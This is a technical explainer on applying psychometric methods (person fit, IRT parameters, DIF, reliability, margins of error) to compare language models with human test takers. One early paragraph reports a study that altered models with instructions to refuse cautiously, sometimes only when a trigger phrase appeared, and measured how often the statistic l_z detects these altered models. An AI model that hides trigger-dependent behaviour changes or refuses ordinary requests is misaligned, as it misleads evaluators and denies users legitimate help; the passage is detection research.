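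Users of l_z often compare it with a standard normal distribution. As *Simplicity Above Elegance* (2026) explains, Snijders showed in 2001 that this comparison is wrong when the ability estimate comes from the same answers. For model 2, the uncorrected value corresponds to an estimated 1.7 percent chance that a person would fit this poorly. Snijders's correction changes l_z to −2.98, which lowers the estimate to 0.1 percent. The exact chance that a person with 30 correct answers would get 15 or fewer of the easy items right is 0.9 percent. Neither approximation is very accurate with so few items, so it is safer to simulate many human test takers from the published parameters and compare the model with them.

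*Can Large Language Model-Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?* (2026) shows why such simulations help. The researchers measured each item's fit with a statistic called infit, which should be close to 1 when answers vary as much as the statistical model predicts. But when they simulated answers that followed the human parameters exactly, at the abilities estimated for the language models, the average infit was 0.88. An infit somewhat below 1 therefore didn't indicate that the language models had answered differently from people.

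Person fit cannot detect anything if all the items are equally difficult, as in the first example, because every set of 30 correct answers is then equally likely. It is also weak when a score is nearly perfect. About 12 percent of people who get 39 of the 40 items in the table right would make their one mistake on an easy item, so a model that does the same is less unusual than it looks.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested the person-fit statistic l_z on models that they had told to behave with maximum caution. The items were 196 requests from a safety benchmark, and a refusal counted as correct. They set the threshold so that l_z would flag 10 percent of unaltered models. It flagged 90 percent of the runs when the instruction applied to only one category of request, and 97 percent when the instruction depended on a trigger phrase. It flagged only 35 percent when the instruction applied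 to every request, because a model that changes evenly looks like an ordinary model with a different ability.

They calibrated these items on other language models, so a poor fit meant that a model's responses were unusual for a language model. When the parameters come from human test-takers, a poor fit may simply mean that different items are hard for models and for people, which the Spanish results suggest is common.

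### The average person and the average over people

The formula with θ set to 0 gives the chance of success for one person of average ability, while facility is the average chance over everyone in the group. On a Rasch item of difficulty 1, the average person has a 27 percent chance, but about 30 percent of a standard normal population would answer correctly. If the item has the same difficulty but a discrimination of 2, the average person's chance is 12 percent and the facility is 22 percent. Facility is higher on these hard items because above-average ability raises the chance of success more than below-average ability lowers it, since a chance that is already low cannot fall much further.

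Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar (2025), in *Can LLMs Reliably Simulate Real Students' Abilities in Mathematics and Reading Comprehension?*, did not keep the two apart. They placed 11 models on a human scale using 489 NAEP items, but took each item's difficulty from its facility, p, instead of using NAEP's parameters:

b = ln((1 − p) / p)

This formula would be exact if everyone had average ability. For an item whose true difficulty is 1, it gives 0.83, and it moves every other difficulty towards 0 in the same way. A model that answers 80 percent of items of difficulty −1 correctly should be at the 65th percentile, but this method would place it at the 71st. On hard items, it would place a model too low. The researchers also fixed item discrimination and the spread of human ability at 1. A Rasch analysis can set one of these freely, but the other has to be estimated from individual answers.

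The main finding, that strong models do better than the average pupil, is unlikely to depend on errors of this size. Llama 3.1 70B, for example, scored at the 99.6th percentile in grade 4 mathematics, the 98.9th in grade 8 and the 96.1st in grade 12. But percentiles this high cannot rank strong models reliably. If all 82 grade 4 mathematics items had difficulty 0, a model at the 99th percentile would get about 75 right, and the 95 percent interval for its percentile would run from the 94th to the 99.9th.

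Säuberli and colleagues used NAEP's own parameters, but not to estimate ability. They assumed that each of their 18 models, after temperature scaling, represented one test taker with an ability of 0. They then calculated that person's chance of success on each item,

P = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(ab))

and correlated it with the model's probability for the correct answer. The assumption is a little inconsistent, because they had fitted the temperatures to the answers of whole groups. It should make little difference to a correlation, though. As a check, they correlated the same predictions with the proportion of pupils who answered correctly, and the results were consistently close to 1.

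The correlations for the models were low, and the pattern across subjects was much the same as in the comparison with facility. Säuberli and colleagues point out that few results were significant, considering that about 5 percent would be significant by chance alone. In parts of grade 4 history, some models had significant negative correlations, so they tended to be more confident on the items that pupils found harder.

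The negative results are striking but uncertain. The grade 4 table above has only 13 multiple-choice items, and with so few, chance alone fairly often produces correlations as large as ±0.5. The models also resemble one another, so several negative correlations may come from the same few items. One possible explanation is that the items pupils found easy relied on pictures the models could not see, while the hard ones asked for facts the models knew, but nobody has tested this.

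### The constant 1.7

All these calculations depend on using the same formula that was used to estimate the parameters. NCES multiplies *a* by 1.7 in its version of the three-parameter model, while Säuberli and colleagues omit this constant from their published equations. Fang and colleagues, who include it, explain that it keeps the values of *a* comparable with those in an older model based on the normal curve. De Ayala notes that textbooks sometimes include such a factor, so a reader cannot assume either version.

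For an item with a = 1, b = 1 and c = 0.2, and a person with ability 0, the two versions are:

With the constant: 0.2 + 0.8 / (1 + exp(1.7)) ≈ 0.32

Without it: 0.2 + 0.8 / (1 + exp(1)) ≈ 0.42

Omitting the constant probably had little effect on the correlations. For the 13 grade 4 history items, predictions with and without it correlate at 0.996, because the omission changes the size of the differences between items much more than their order.

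The scaling factor of 1.7 matters more for estimating ability. If the 40 items in the first example came from NAEP, with a = 1, b = 0 and c = 0, the correct estimate for 30 right answers would be 1.10 / 1.7, or 0.65. This would put the model at the 74th percentile instead of the 86th.

### Which scale, and whose average?

An ability scale has no natural zero or unit. Adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty would leave all the predicted probabilities unchanged. According to NCES's *NAEP Scales*, the agency's staff set the zero and unit with arbitrary constants, such as a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and later convert the results to a scale of 0 to 300 or 0 to 500. The published item parameters stay on the original scale, so comparing a model with NAEP's reported scores also requires the conversion constants.

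According to NCES, the original scale has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 "in most cases", so a researcher should check before treating 0 as the average pupil's score. If the current and previous assessments followed the same framework, NCES calibrates items on data from both, so 0 may be the average across two groups of pupils tested years apart.

Many NAEP subjects also have more than one scale. NCES's *U.S. History Assessment IRT Parameters* lists four for each grade tested, covering democracy, culture, technology and America's role in the world. NCES estimates the parameters for each scale separately, and Säuberli and colleagues found that some items belong to several scales, with different parameters on each. A model therefore has a separate ability on each of the four history scales. If a researcher divides 40 items equally among them, each ability is estimated from 10 items, and its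 standard error is about twice as large as it would be with all 40.

Cambridge rescaled the difficulty values in its reading dataset before release, but Säuberli and colleagues found no precise account of how, so they left the whole dataset out of their IRT analysis. The Cambridge University Press & Assessment page for the dataset does not explain the rescaling either. Without that explanation, published difficulties of 60 and 80 could correspond to 0 and 1 on the original scale, or to 0 and 2. A model that answers half of the items at 80 correctly, with no guessing, would be at the 84th percentile in the first case and the 98th in the second. The published values can still show which items are harder if the rescaling kept their order.

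Researchers who have individual human answers can avoid this problem by making their own scale. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) fitted a model with one parameter per item to people's answers and set the mean ability to 0 and the standard deviation to 1. It then scored the language models with the same item parameters, so the researchers knew exactly which people the scale described.

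### Missing standard errors

Published item parameters are estimates, but NAEP's 2010 history table gives no standard errors for them, and neither does another NCES table of item parameters. NCES treats the parameters as known once it has estimated them. An outsider who does the same gets a standard error for the model's ability that is too small, and cannot tell by how much.

Takayama and Shimizu found that the typical standard error of a model's ability was 0.175 when they treated the item parameters as exact and 0.239 when they allowed for error in them, an increase of more than a third. Their items and calibration sample were very different from NAEP's, so the increase for NAEP could be much smaller or larger.

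The effect of these errors also depends on whether they are independent. In the 40-item Rasch example, if each difficulty has an independent standard error of 0.1, the errors mostly cancel out, and the average difficulty has a standard error of only about 0.016. But if a flaw in the calibration makes every difficulty 0.1 too high, the model's estimated ability will also be 0.1 too high, however many items it answers.

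## Which analyses need the answers of individual test takers?

Facilities and response distributions describe one item at a time. An analysis of how test takers' answers to different items are related needs the individual answers, or at least a table computed from them.

Suppose that 100 people answer two items and each item gets 50 correct answers. Anywhere from 0 to 50 people could have answered both correctly. In general, if shares p and q of the people answer the two items correctly, the share who answer both correctly can range from p + q − 1 (or 0 if that is negative) to the smaller of p and q.

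This range matters for reliability, the degree to which a test ranks people consistently. A common measure for items scored right or wrong is Kuder-Richardson formula 20, or KR-20:

KR-20 = k / (k − 1) × (1 − Σ p(1 − p) / V)

Here k is the number of items, p is each item's facility, the sum runs over all items, and V is the variance of the total scores. In the two-item test the sum is always 0.5, but V depends on how many people got both items right.

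| | Both right | One right | Neither right | V | KR-20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers always agree | 50 | 0 | 50 | 1 | 1 |
| Answers are independent | 25 | 50 | 25 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Answers never agree | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 | undefined |

In the bottom row everyone has a total score of 1, so the test does not rank anyone.

The toy examination taken by Ana, Ben, Chloe, Dev and Eva has a KR-20 of −0.76, mainly because the people who got item 4 right did badly on the other items. If we rearrange the answers within each column so that Ana and Ben get all four items right, Chloe two, Dev one and Eva none, KR-20 rises to 0.88, although the response distributions do not change.

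### Small tables that would restore the missing analyses

An examination body could make most of these analyses possible without publishing anyone's answers. To calculate reliability, an outsider who has the facilities needs only the variance of the total scores. In a test of 40 items that all have a facility of 0.6, the sum in the formula is 9.6. KR-20 is then 0.75 if the total scores have a standard deviation of 6, and 0.87 if the standard deviation is 8.

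The item-total correlation, the common measure of discrimination, takes one more number per item: the average total score of the people who answered that item correctly. If M₁ is that average, M is everyone's average and S is the standard deviation of the totals, then

r = (M₁ − M) / S × √(p / (1 − p))

The facilities give an average score of 24 across all test takers on the 40-item test. With a standard deviation of 6, an item would have a correlation of 0.41 if the test takers who answered it correctly averaged 26, and −0.20 if they averaged 23.

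An outsider needs the option counts for separate score bands to find out which distractors attract weaker test takers. The table divides 300 test takers into thirds by total score. The option totals are the same in both versions and follow the 60/25/10/5 split of the invented item used earlier to explain KL divergence.

| | Everyone | B attracts weaker people (bottom, middle, top third) | B attracts stronger people (bottom, middle, top third) |
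|---|---|---|---|
| A (key) | 180 | 35, 60, 85 | 65, 60, 55 |
| B | 75 | 45, 24, 6 | 10, 25, 40 |
| C | 30 | 12, 11, 7 | 16, 10, 4 |
| D | 15 | 8, 5, 2 | 9, 5, 1 |

If B attracts weaker candidates, a language model that chooses B makes a typical weak candidate's mistake. But if it attracts stronger candidates, the item may have a second defensible answer, and the model's choice may reflect knowledge that is missing from the answer key. Chen and colleagues found that models' choices of distractors correlated at 0.32 with those of Cambridge candidates. They also measured whether each distractor attracted weaker or stronger test takers, and there the correlation between models and people was only 0.09. The models therefore matched how popular the distractors were much better than they matched which candidates chose them.

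Some analyses depend on how pairs of items relate. A test may measure two abilities, such as algebra and reading, even though it reports one score. People who get one algebra item right will then tend to get the other algebra items right, with a weaker tendency for the reading items. Factor analysis can find such groups from the item covariance matrix. For each pair of items, of which a 40-item test has 780, the matrix gives the share of people who got both right minus the product of the shares who got each one right.

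A smaller table is enough to check whether items that share a passage depend on each other. For each pair of items, it gives the share of test takers who got both right. If two Rasch items have difficulty 0 and abilities follow a standard normal curve, about 29 people in 100 should get both right. If 40 do, the items have something in common beyond the ability the test measures, perhaps a sentence that some readers misunderstood. This can't be seen from the facilities, because both are 0.5 in either case. A passage with five items has ten pairs, so the body would have to publish ten shares.

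The same covariance matrix would show whether people's errors cluster as models' errors do. People who miss an item on fractions may tend to miss an item on percentages, while models may tend to miss items that contain tables. The researcher would also need answers from many models, or many varied runs, because a single set of answers has no covariances.

Facilities are enough to calculate the average agreement between one model and a group of people. Suppose a model takes the toy examination and misses only item 4. It agrees with 80, 60, 40 and 60 percent of the people on the four items, so the average agreement is 60 percent. This average does not show whether the model resembles any particular person. In the original table, Ana and Ben have exactly the same pattern of right and wrong answers as the model. The average is still 60 percent in the rearranged table, where nobody does.

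Person-fit statistics such as l_z raise a similar problem, because they compare an AI model with hypothetical people who follow the IRT model exactly. Real people also run out of time, lose concentration or skip a topic at school, so odd response patterns may be more common than the IRT parameters imply. In the earlier example, an AI model answered 15 questions correctly on the easy half of a test and 15 on the hard half. A table of how many people got each combination of scores on the two halves would help show how unusual that result is.

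An outsider can estimate the item difficulties in the Rasch model, the simplest IRT model, from the proportion of people who answered each item correctly and the number of people at each total score, as long as everyone answered the same items. This works because the total score is a sufficient statistic for ability in the Rasch model. Models with a discrimination parameter need more data. Some methods fit them approximately from data on pairs of items, but the guessing parameter is hard to estimate this way.

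To check whether the fitted curve is right, one needs the share of correct answers at different levels of ability. One item in NCES's parameter table for grade 4 reading has a discrimination of 1.12, a difficulty of 1.30 and a guessing parameter of 0.27. Under the agency's formula, a pupil's chance of answering it correctly is 28 percent at an ability of −1, 33 percent at 0, 53 percent at 1 and 85 percent at 2. An outsider can draw this curve but cannot compare it with how pupils at those levels did.

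The table lists what a body would have to publish in addition to facilities for a 40-item test that everyone took in full.

| Analysis | Smallest useful addition | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Variance of total scores | 1 number |
| Item-total discrimination | The variance, and the average total of those who got each item right | 41 numbers |
| Refitting the Rasch model | Number of people at each total score | 41 counts |
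| Dependence within a five-item passage | Share who got both items right, for each pair | 10 shares |
| Checking IRT curves | Correct answers to each item in ten score bands, and the size of each band | 410 counts |
| Human person fit, easy half against hard half | Number of people at each combination of the two scores | 441 counts |
| Which distractors attract weaker people | Option counts in three score bands | 480 counts |
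| Number of abilities, clustering of errors | Item covariance matrix | 780 covariances |
| Whether an item disadvantages one of two groups | Right and wrong answers by group in ten score bands | 1,600 counts |

None of these tables has a row for an individual, but an examining body with few candidates would have to merge small cells to protect their privacy.

### Does the Cambridge dataset include discrimination values?

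Säuberli and colleagues left discrimination out of their analysis, writing that no values were available in their datasets. But Cambridge University Press & Assessment and Liusie and colleagues both list option-level discrimination values as part of the reading dataset.

The best evidence comes from Chen and colleagues, who used the values. Their copy of the file has a discrimination value for each of its 793 items, with an average of 0.335, and option-level statistics for 502. So Cambridge does supply discrimination values, and the statement by Säuberli and colleagues is wrong as a general description of the dataset. The teams may have had different versions of the file, since Liusie and colleagues counted 772 items. Readers cannot check this against a public copy because the licence forbids users to share the file.

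The statement also needs a qualification for NAEP, which provides no item-total correlations but does list the discrimination parameter a in its tables. Säuberli and colleagues used this parameter in their own IRT analysis.

With ready-made discrimination values, a researcher can test whether a model recognises items that separate strong readers from weak ones. Chen and colleagues gave 42 models each item with its key and asked them to predict its discrimination, using four prompts per model. They then calculated the rank correlation between the predicted and real values among items written for the same level of English. The median correlation was 0.01, and the best of the 168 combinations of model and prompt reached 0.17. Predictions based only on the items' published difficulty for people did better, because harder items in this dataset tend to discriminate less, but their correlation was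 still only 0.25.

Outsiders could calculate the reliability of a test from the released values if they knew which items belonged to it. The standard deviation of the total scores equals the sum of r√(p(1 − p)) over all the items, where p is the facility and r is the item-total correlation. Forty items with a facility of 0.6 and a correlation of 0.306 give a standard deviation of 6, and so a KR-20 of 0.75. But the Cambridge file does not identify the original test forms. It also contains no individual answers, so nobody can recalculate the values for a different group of candidates. Recalculating them would help explain why average discrimination falls from 0.41 at the intermediate level (B1) to 0.24 at the most advanced (C2), since different people sat the two sets of items.

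### When one group does worse on an item

Suppose an examination body reports that 70 percent of group 1 and 55 percent of group 2 answered an item correctly. The item may be unfair to group 2, or group 2 may know less of the subject. Differential item functioning (DIF) is a difference between two groups' performance on an item when people of equal ability are compared. The group percentages alone cannot show whether the item has DIF.

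Each row of the next table describes 1,000 people in each group, divided into strong and weak by their scores on the rest of the test. All three rows give 70 percent for group 1 and 55 percent for group 2.

| | Group 1, strong | Group 1, weak | Group 2, strong | Group 2, weak | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No DIF | 80% of 750 | 40% of 250 | 80% of 375 | 40% of 625 | 0 |
| DIF against group 2 | 85% of 500 | 55% of 500 | 72% of 500 | 38% of 500 | −1.72 |
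| DIF against group 1 | 74% of 900 | 34% of 100 | 83% of 300 | 43% of 700 | +1.14 |

In the top row, strong people do equally well in both groups, and so do weak people, but group 1 has more strong people. In the bottom row, the item disadvantages group 1 even though group 1 has the higher percentage.

The last column is the Mantel-Haenszel statistic, in the version given by Maeda and Lu (2025), in *Finding Words Associated with DIF*. For each score band, let R₁ and W₁ be the numbers of right and wrong answers in group 1, R₂ and W₂ those in group 2, and N the number of people in the band. Then

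α = Σ(R₁W₂ / N) / Σ(R₂W₁ / N)

D = −2.35 ln α

with both sums running over the bands. By the usual convention, DIF is negligible if D is between −1 and 1 or does not differ significantly from 0. It is large if D is at least 1.5 in size and significantly greater than 1. The middle row meets that standard, while the bottom row counts as intermediate.

Maeda and Lu write that a DIF analysis needs responses from hundreds or even thousands of people per group for each item. They studied 42,176 items from American state tests, whose writers had followed guidelines for avoiding bias. About 6 percent still reached the intermediate threshold for DIF between girls and boys, and about 1 percent reached the large one. They warn that DIF does not prove an item unfair, because one group may know more about a part of the syllabus that the test is meant to cover. They also trained language models to predict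 DIF from an item's text. The predictions explained only 4 to 32 percent of the variation, depending on the groups compared, so reading the items is a poor substitute for response data.

Other aggregated statistics can narrow the possibilities. Suppose the body also publishes each group's average ability and the item's parameters. If the item fits the Rasch model and ability has a standard deviation of 1 in both groups, an item without DIF would produce percentages of 70 and 55 when the averages are about 0.78 apart. If the averages are equal, the whole gap is DIF. This check can reveal an overall disadvantage but not one that affects only weaker or only stronger people. It also assumes that the item parameters are right and that the rest of the test is fair to both groups.

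### DIF between people and models

Researchers can treat people and models as the two groups. Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning*, did this with full human response matrices from two tests. In one, 931 students answered 22 chemistry items. In the other, more than 4,800 people answered 40 quantitative items from a university entrance examination, and a testing institute gave the researchers access to these data. The researchers ran six chatbots 20 times on each test.

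The researchers compared people and chatbots with the same rest score, which is the number of correct answers on all the other items. They excluded people whose scores fell outside the chatbots' range. They used both the Mantel-Haenszel statistic and logistic regression. The regression estimates the chance of a correct answer from the rest score, the group and the interaction between them, so it can detect an item that favours chatbots at one level of ability and people at another.

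As a placebo test, the researchers also replaced the chatbots with a random sample of people 50 times and repeated the analysis, which should then find no DIF. Mantel-Haenszel produced many false alarms. Logistic regression produced none on the entrance examination, but it flagged three chemistry items in at least 8 of the 50 trials. Those items hardly separated strong students from weak ones (their item-rest correlations were 0.11 or less), so the researchers recommend the method only for items with a correlation of at least 0.20. Matching, trimming, the placebo test and this correlation filter all use individual human answers.

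Their results need care because one method's direction labels are probably reversed. Logistic regression and Mantel-Haenszel flagged the same 20 items across the two tests, but in opposite directions every time, and noise would not produce such complete disagreement. The Mantel-Haenszel labels are more likely to be wrong, because the direction from logistic regression matches the raw gap on all ten chemistry items. On item 6, for example, 92 percent of students and 48 percent of chatbot runs were correct. Logistic regression indicates a disadvantage for chatbots on this item, and Mantel-Haenszel indicates an advantage. The researchers cite it as a case where DIF runs against the raw gap. That can happen, as in the bottom row of the table above, but this item is weak evidence of it.

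The 120 chatbot runs also can't be treated like 120 people, because 20 runs of one chatbot may repeat the same mistakes. The chatbots' scores formed two clusters, one for older versions and one for newer, so there were few scores in between to match with people's. Matching is even harder with stronger models, because a model that gets 39 of 40 items right can only be compared with people who did about as well, and there may be hardly any.

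Even with complete data on both people and models, a researcher must make an assumption about which items work the same way for both. Wallin and Huang (2026), in *Differential Item Functioning*, give an example with five Rasch items and two groups, which here can be people and models. Suppose three items work the same way for both groups, and the other two are easier for models than for people of the same ability, by 0.6 and 0.8 on the ability scale. A researcher who wrongly assumes that the item with the 0.8 advantage works the same way for both will overestimate the models' average ability by 0.8. The three fair items will then seem 0.8 too hard for models, and the remaining item 0.2 too hard. Both descriptions predict exactly the same answers, so no amount of data can show which is correct.

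Analysts deal with this by choosing anchor items, which they assume work the same way in both groups, or by assuming that most items are free of DIF. Either assumption is often plausible for groups of pupils in the same school system, but there is much less reason to believe it when comparing people with language models. A researcher can still show that one item is unusually easy for models compared with another, because that difference does not depend on the anchor.

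Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) had to make a similar choice when they compared translated versions of a benchmark in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* They gave 102 language models 250 mathematics problems in each of 11 languages, and used as anchors the quarter of the items whose difficulty ranking changed least between languages. When they fitted both difficulty and discrimination, agreement between the languages' item rankings was about 0.53 for difficulty but only 0.19 for discrimination, on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings). If an item's discrimination changes this much between languages for the same models, the value published for human test takers may be a poor guide to how well the item separates models.

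A researcher without individual human answers can also fit item difficulties to the models' response matrix, use anchor items to put them on the same scale as the published difficulties for people, and compare the two. A few published parameters per item then replace the human response matrix, provided that they describe people's answers correctly.

### Do item parameters already contain the missing information?

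One could object that item parameters make individual answers unnecessary. The parameters give the probability of any pattern of right and wrong answers at a given ability, and averaging that probability over the distribution of ability gives the expected share of test takers with that pattern. Reliability, item-total correlations and covariances can all be calculated from these shares. For the two items of difficulty 0 discussed above, 29 percent of test takers should get both right, which gives a KR-20 of about 0.30.

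A calibrated discrimination parameter contains information from individual answers that a facility does not, because the examination body estimated it from how answers to different items are related. Such parameters are also plentiful. For example, *IRT Parameters for the National Assessment of Education Progress*, a software package, collects NAEP's parameters from 1990 to 2015.

But the calculation gives the right answer only if the IRT model is true, which requires one ability to explain everything the two items have in common. If the items share a passage and 40 percent of people actually get both right, instead of the calculated 29 percent, KR-20 for the pair is 0.75. In a long test where the other items determine the spread of ability, a Rasch calibration could still give both items a difficulty of 0, so the published parameters would not reveal the extra dependence between them.

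Outsiders cannot use answers simulated from the item parameters in place of real ones for these analyses. The simulated answers will fit the IRT model, reflect a single ability and show no dependence within passages, because the simulation assumes all of this. If the examination body calibrated each item once for all test takers, the simulated answers will also show no DIF.

Published IRT parameters are a reasonable basis for estimating reliability or for judging whether an AI model's answers are roughly plausible for a person. Individual test takers' answers are still needed to check whether the IRT model fits, how many abilities a test measures, or whether an item works the same way for two groups. How much an outsider can trust the parameters depends on what checks the examination body made before publishing them and whether it reports the results.

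### Gaps in complete data

Even NAEP's staff, who have every pupil's answers, do not have a complete response matrix, because NAEP divides its items into blocks and gives each pupil only some of them. Suppose an assessment has ten blocks, each pupil answers two, and 9,000 pupils take part. If the programme uses every pair of blocks equally often, 1,800 pupils answer any given item, but only 200 answer both of two items from different blocks. The estimate of the covariance between those items is therefore much less precise than the estimates of their facilities. If the programme never gives two particular blocks to the same pupil, there is no direct evidence of how answers to items in one block are related to answers to items in the other.

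Total scores are also not comparable between pupils who answered different blocks, so for its classical item statistics NAEP correlates each item with the score on its own block instead of the whole test. A block has far fewer items, so its score is a less reliable measure of ability, and each item makes up more of it. These statistics are therefore a less precise check on the IRT model, which NAEP has to rely on for analyses across blocks.

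Other response matrices are complete but lack the questions. In *Open InfoSecCAT*, Piromsopa and Aksharanandana (2026) published the answer key and every option that 276 students chose on a 50-item computer-security examination, but withheld the wording to avoid exposing questions still in use. Anyone can calculate the examination's reliability, look for items that depend on each other or see which distractors attracted weaker students, but outsiders cannot put the questions to a language model. The sample is also small. The researchers describe 276 people as barely enough for stable estimates of difficulty and discrimination, and put the number needed for guessing parameters at about 1,000 or more.

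## How much can a small set of released questions settle?

Outsiders who test a language model on released items usually want to know how it would do on the whole item bank. If the released set is small, another set from the same bank might have given a different result. The released items also may not be typical of the bank. If they are easier for the model than the live items, its score will overstate how well it would do on the whole bank, however many items are released.

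A margin of error accounts only for chance variation in which questions are drawn. Suppose a model would get 85 percent on the whole bank but 90 percent on the released questions, because they are easier for it. A test on 2,000 released questions would typically give a narrow interval of about 89 to 91 percent, which excludes the model's score on the whole bank.

### Margins of error

The table gives 95 percent intervals for three kinds of result, assuming the items are independent random draws from the bank. The last three rows match the sizes of the NAEP economics, NAEP reading and Cambridge sets that Säuberli and colleagues used.

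| Items | Correlation of 0.3 | Score of about 90% | Gap of 3 points between two models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | −0.07 to 0.60 | 74% to 97% | −8 to 14 |
| 93 | 0.10 to 0.47 | 83% to 95% | −3 to 9 |
| 252 | 0.18 to 0.41 | 86% to 93% | −0.7 to 6.7 |
| 504 | 0.22 to 0.38 | 87% to 92% | 0.4 to 5.6 |

The correlation column uses Fisher's transformation, which converts a correlation r to

z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

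With n items, the Fisher-transformed correlation, z, has a standard error of about 1 / √(n − 3). For a correlation of 0.3 on 30 items, z is 0.310 and the 95% margin is 1.96 / √27, or 0.377. Converted back to correlations, the interval runs from −0.07 to 0.60, so the result is compatible with both no relation and a strong one. The interval around a correlation of 0.3 excludes zero only with at least 44 items.

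The usual 95 percent interval for a score is p ± 1.96√(p(1 − p) / n), where p is the proportion correct and n is the number of questions. It works badly for small sets and high scores. A score of 27 out of 30 gives an interval of 79 to 101 percent, and a score of 30 out of 30 gives an interval of zero width. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated many tests with known true accuracies. With 100 questions, the usual interval contained the true value only 92.5 percent of the time. They recommend a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which the table uses. For a score of 30 out of 30, the Wilson interval is 89 to 100 percent.

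The last column compares two strong models item by item, as *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends. Suppose model A alone is right on 6 percent of items, model B alone is right on 3 percent, and A scores 95 percent overall and B scores 92. The per-item difference has a variance of 0.06 + 0.03 − 0.03², or 0.0891, so the standard error of the gap is √(0.0891 / n). A reader with only the two published scores must treat them as separate samples, which makes the interval about 17 percent wider.

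Even 504 items would reveal this gap only about 62 percent of the time. Reaching 80 percent would take about 780 items, or 969 in Miller's own example, where the two models' scores differ a little more from item to item.

Running each model several times helps only to a limited extent. In Miller's example with 198 questions, the smallest gap between models that can be reliably detected is 13.2 points with one run per model and 7.5 with ten. By the same formula, unlimited runs would reduce it only to 6.6, because the result would still depend on which questions happened to be chosen.

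### Items that share a passage

Questions on the same passage provide less information than the same number of unrelated ones. Survey statisticians estimate the loss with the design effect:

effective number of items = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the average number of items per passage. The within-passage correlation ρ measures how much more similar a model's results are on two items from the same passage than on two items from different passages.

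The part of the Cambridge dataset that Liusie and colleagues analysed has 448 questions on 78 passages, or 5.7 per passage. With a ρ of 0.1, those questions are equivalent to about 304 independent ones, and with a ρ of 0.5, to about 133. If a model always got all or none of a passage's questions right, they would be equivalent to 78.

Miller's results for Anthropic models suggest that a ρ of 0.1 is reasonable for this kind of test. On RACE-H, a set of English examination questions for Chinese high-school students, allowing for shared passages made the standard error 1.10 times as large, which implies a ρ of about 0.09. But on DROP, another reading benchmark, the standard error was 3.05 times as large. That implies a ρ of about 0.5, and means its 9,622 questions give about as much precision as 1,030 independent ones.

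The loss matters most in small subsets. At C2, the most advanced level, Liusie and colleagues had 39 questions on six passages, equivalent to about 25 independent questions if ρ is 0.1. Six passages are also too few to estimate ρ reliably. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested the common remedy of resampling whole groups of questions to see how much the score varies. With 100 mathematics problems from ten templates, the resulting 95 percent intervals contained the true score 85 percent of the time. With 40 programming tasks from two software projects, they contained it 53 percent of the time.

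Qiu gets better intervals by estimating ρ from other data. For the programming tasks, the results of ten earlier AI systems predicted to within 3 percent how much a typical new system's score would vary, as long as the tasks came from at least two projects. A researcher with the Cambridge questions could similarly estimate ρ from earlier models' answers on all 78 passages and apply that estimate to the six at C2.

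Items made from one template overlap even more than items on one passage. Over repeated draws, a model's score on 100 mathematics problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when each problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when ten templates supplied ten problems each. Qiu estimated ρ at 0.74. If examination items behaved the same way, the 528 medical items made from one template on colds and influenza would provide little more information than a single item.

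### Many models on the same items

Säuberli and colleagues correlated the probabilities of 18 models with human results, separately for each grade and subject in NAEP and each level in the Cambridge set. If there were ten such subsets and no real relation in any of them, about nine of the 180 correlations would be significant at the 5 percent level by chance.

These chance findings would tend to occur together, because the models resemble one another. If any two models' probabilities correlate at 0.8 across items, then when one model shows a false correlation in some subset, each of the others has a more than 40 percent chance of showing one in the same direction. Significant results across many models can therefore come from one unlucky set of items.

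A real replication needs new items, because all 18 models answered the same ones. The design effect formula also applies here, with models in place of items: 18 / (1 + 17 × 0.8) is about 1.2. If the assumed 0.8 is right, averaging the 18 correlations reduces the error from the choice of items about as much as using 1.2 independent sets of items would, and adding more models could never raise that figure above 1.25. Drawing the models from several families may not help much either, since Säuberli and colleagues found that models of similar size resembled each other even when they came from different families.

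A researcher can use the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. With 180 tests, a correlation on 30 items would have to exceed about 0.60 to be significant. On 115 items, the number at level B1 in Liusie and colleagues' version of the Cambridge data, it would have to exceed about 0.33, or somewhat more because of the shared passages. Säuberli and colleagues' correlations at that level ranged from 0.32 to 0.56, so chance is unlikely to explain most of them. A researcher could also average the models' probabilities first and run one test per subset.

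Rankings of models have the same problem. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, simulated four equally good models on 400 shared questions and compared every pair. At least one pair appeared to differ in 19 percent of the simulations without the Bonferroni correction and in 4 percent with it. Mandujano Reyes also compared six real models that scored between 24 and 29 percent on 1,497 questions. Five of the 15 pairs differed significantly before the correction and three after it, and one of those three narrowly missed significance under another reasonable method. Most sets of released examination items have far fewer than 1,497 questions.

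### How release selects items

Examination bodies do not choose items for release at random. According to an archived page for the National Center for Education Statistics' *NAEP Questions Tool*, only a small portion of each assessment is public, and the released questions do not fully cover its content, skills or range of difficulty.

Released questions tend to be old. A model will score higher if copies of the questions have had time to enter its training data. It will score lower if the answer key is out of date, as when a medical guideline has changed and the model recommends the current treatment. The statistics on human performance are also old, and today's candidates might find the same questions easier or harder.

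Exam bodies retire items for different reasons, and those reasons can affect a model's score differently. If an item leaked, a model may have seen it, which would raise the score. If an item is ambiguous, even a model that knows the subject may miss it. An item retired only because of heavy use may be typical of the bank. The file of 667 retired USMLE items does not list reasons for retirement, so outsiders cannot tell whether the selection raises or lowers a model's score.

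NAEP releases items in whole blocks. The National Assessment Governing Board's *Reporting, Release, and Dissemination of NAEP Results Policy Statement* calls for at least one released block for each subject and grade with results, though the Board may approve exceptions, for example to protect item security. A single block may favour topics that a model knows well or badly. Whether this raises or lowers the model's score is unknown, but the margin of error should be wider than the table suggests. If the 204 history items came in blocks of 15 with a correlation of 0.05 within each block, they would give about as much precision as 120 independent items.

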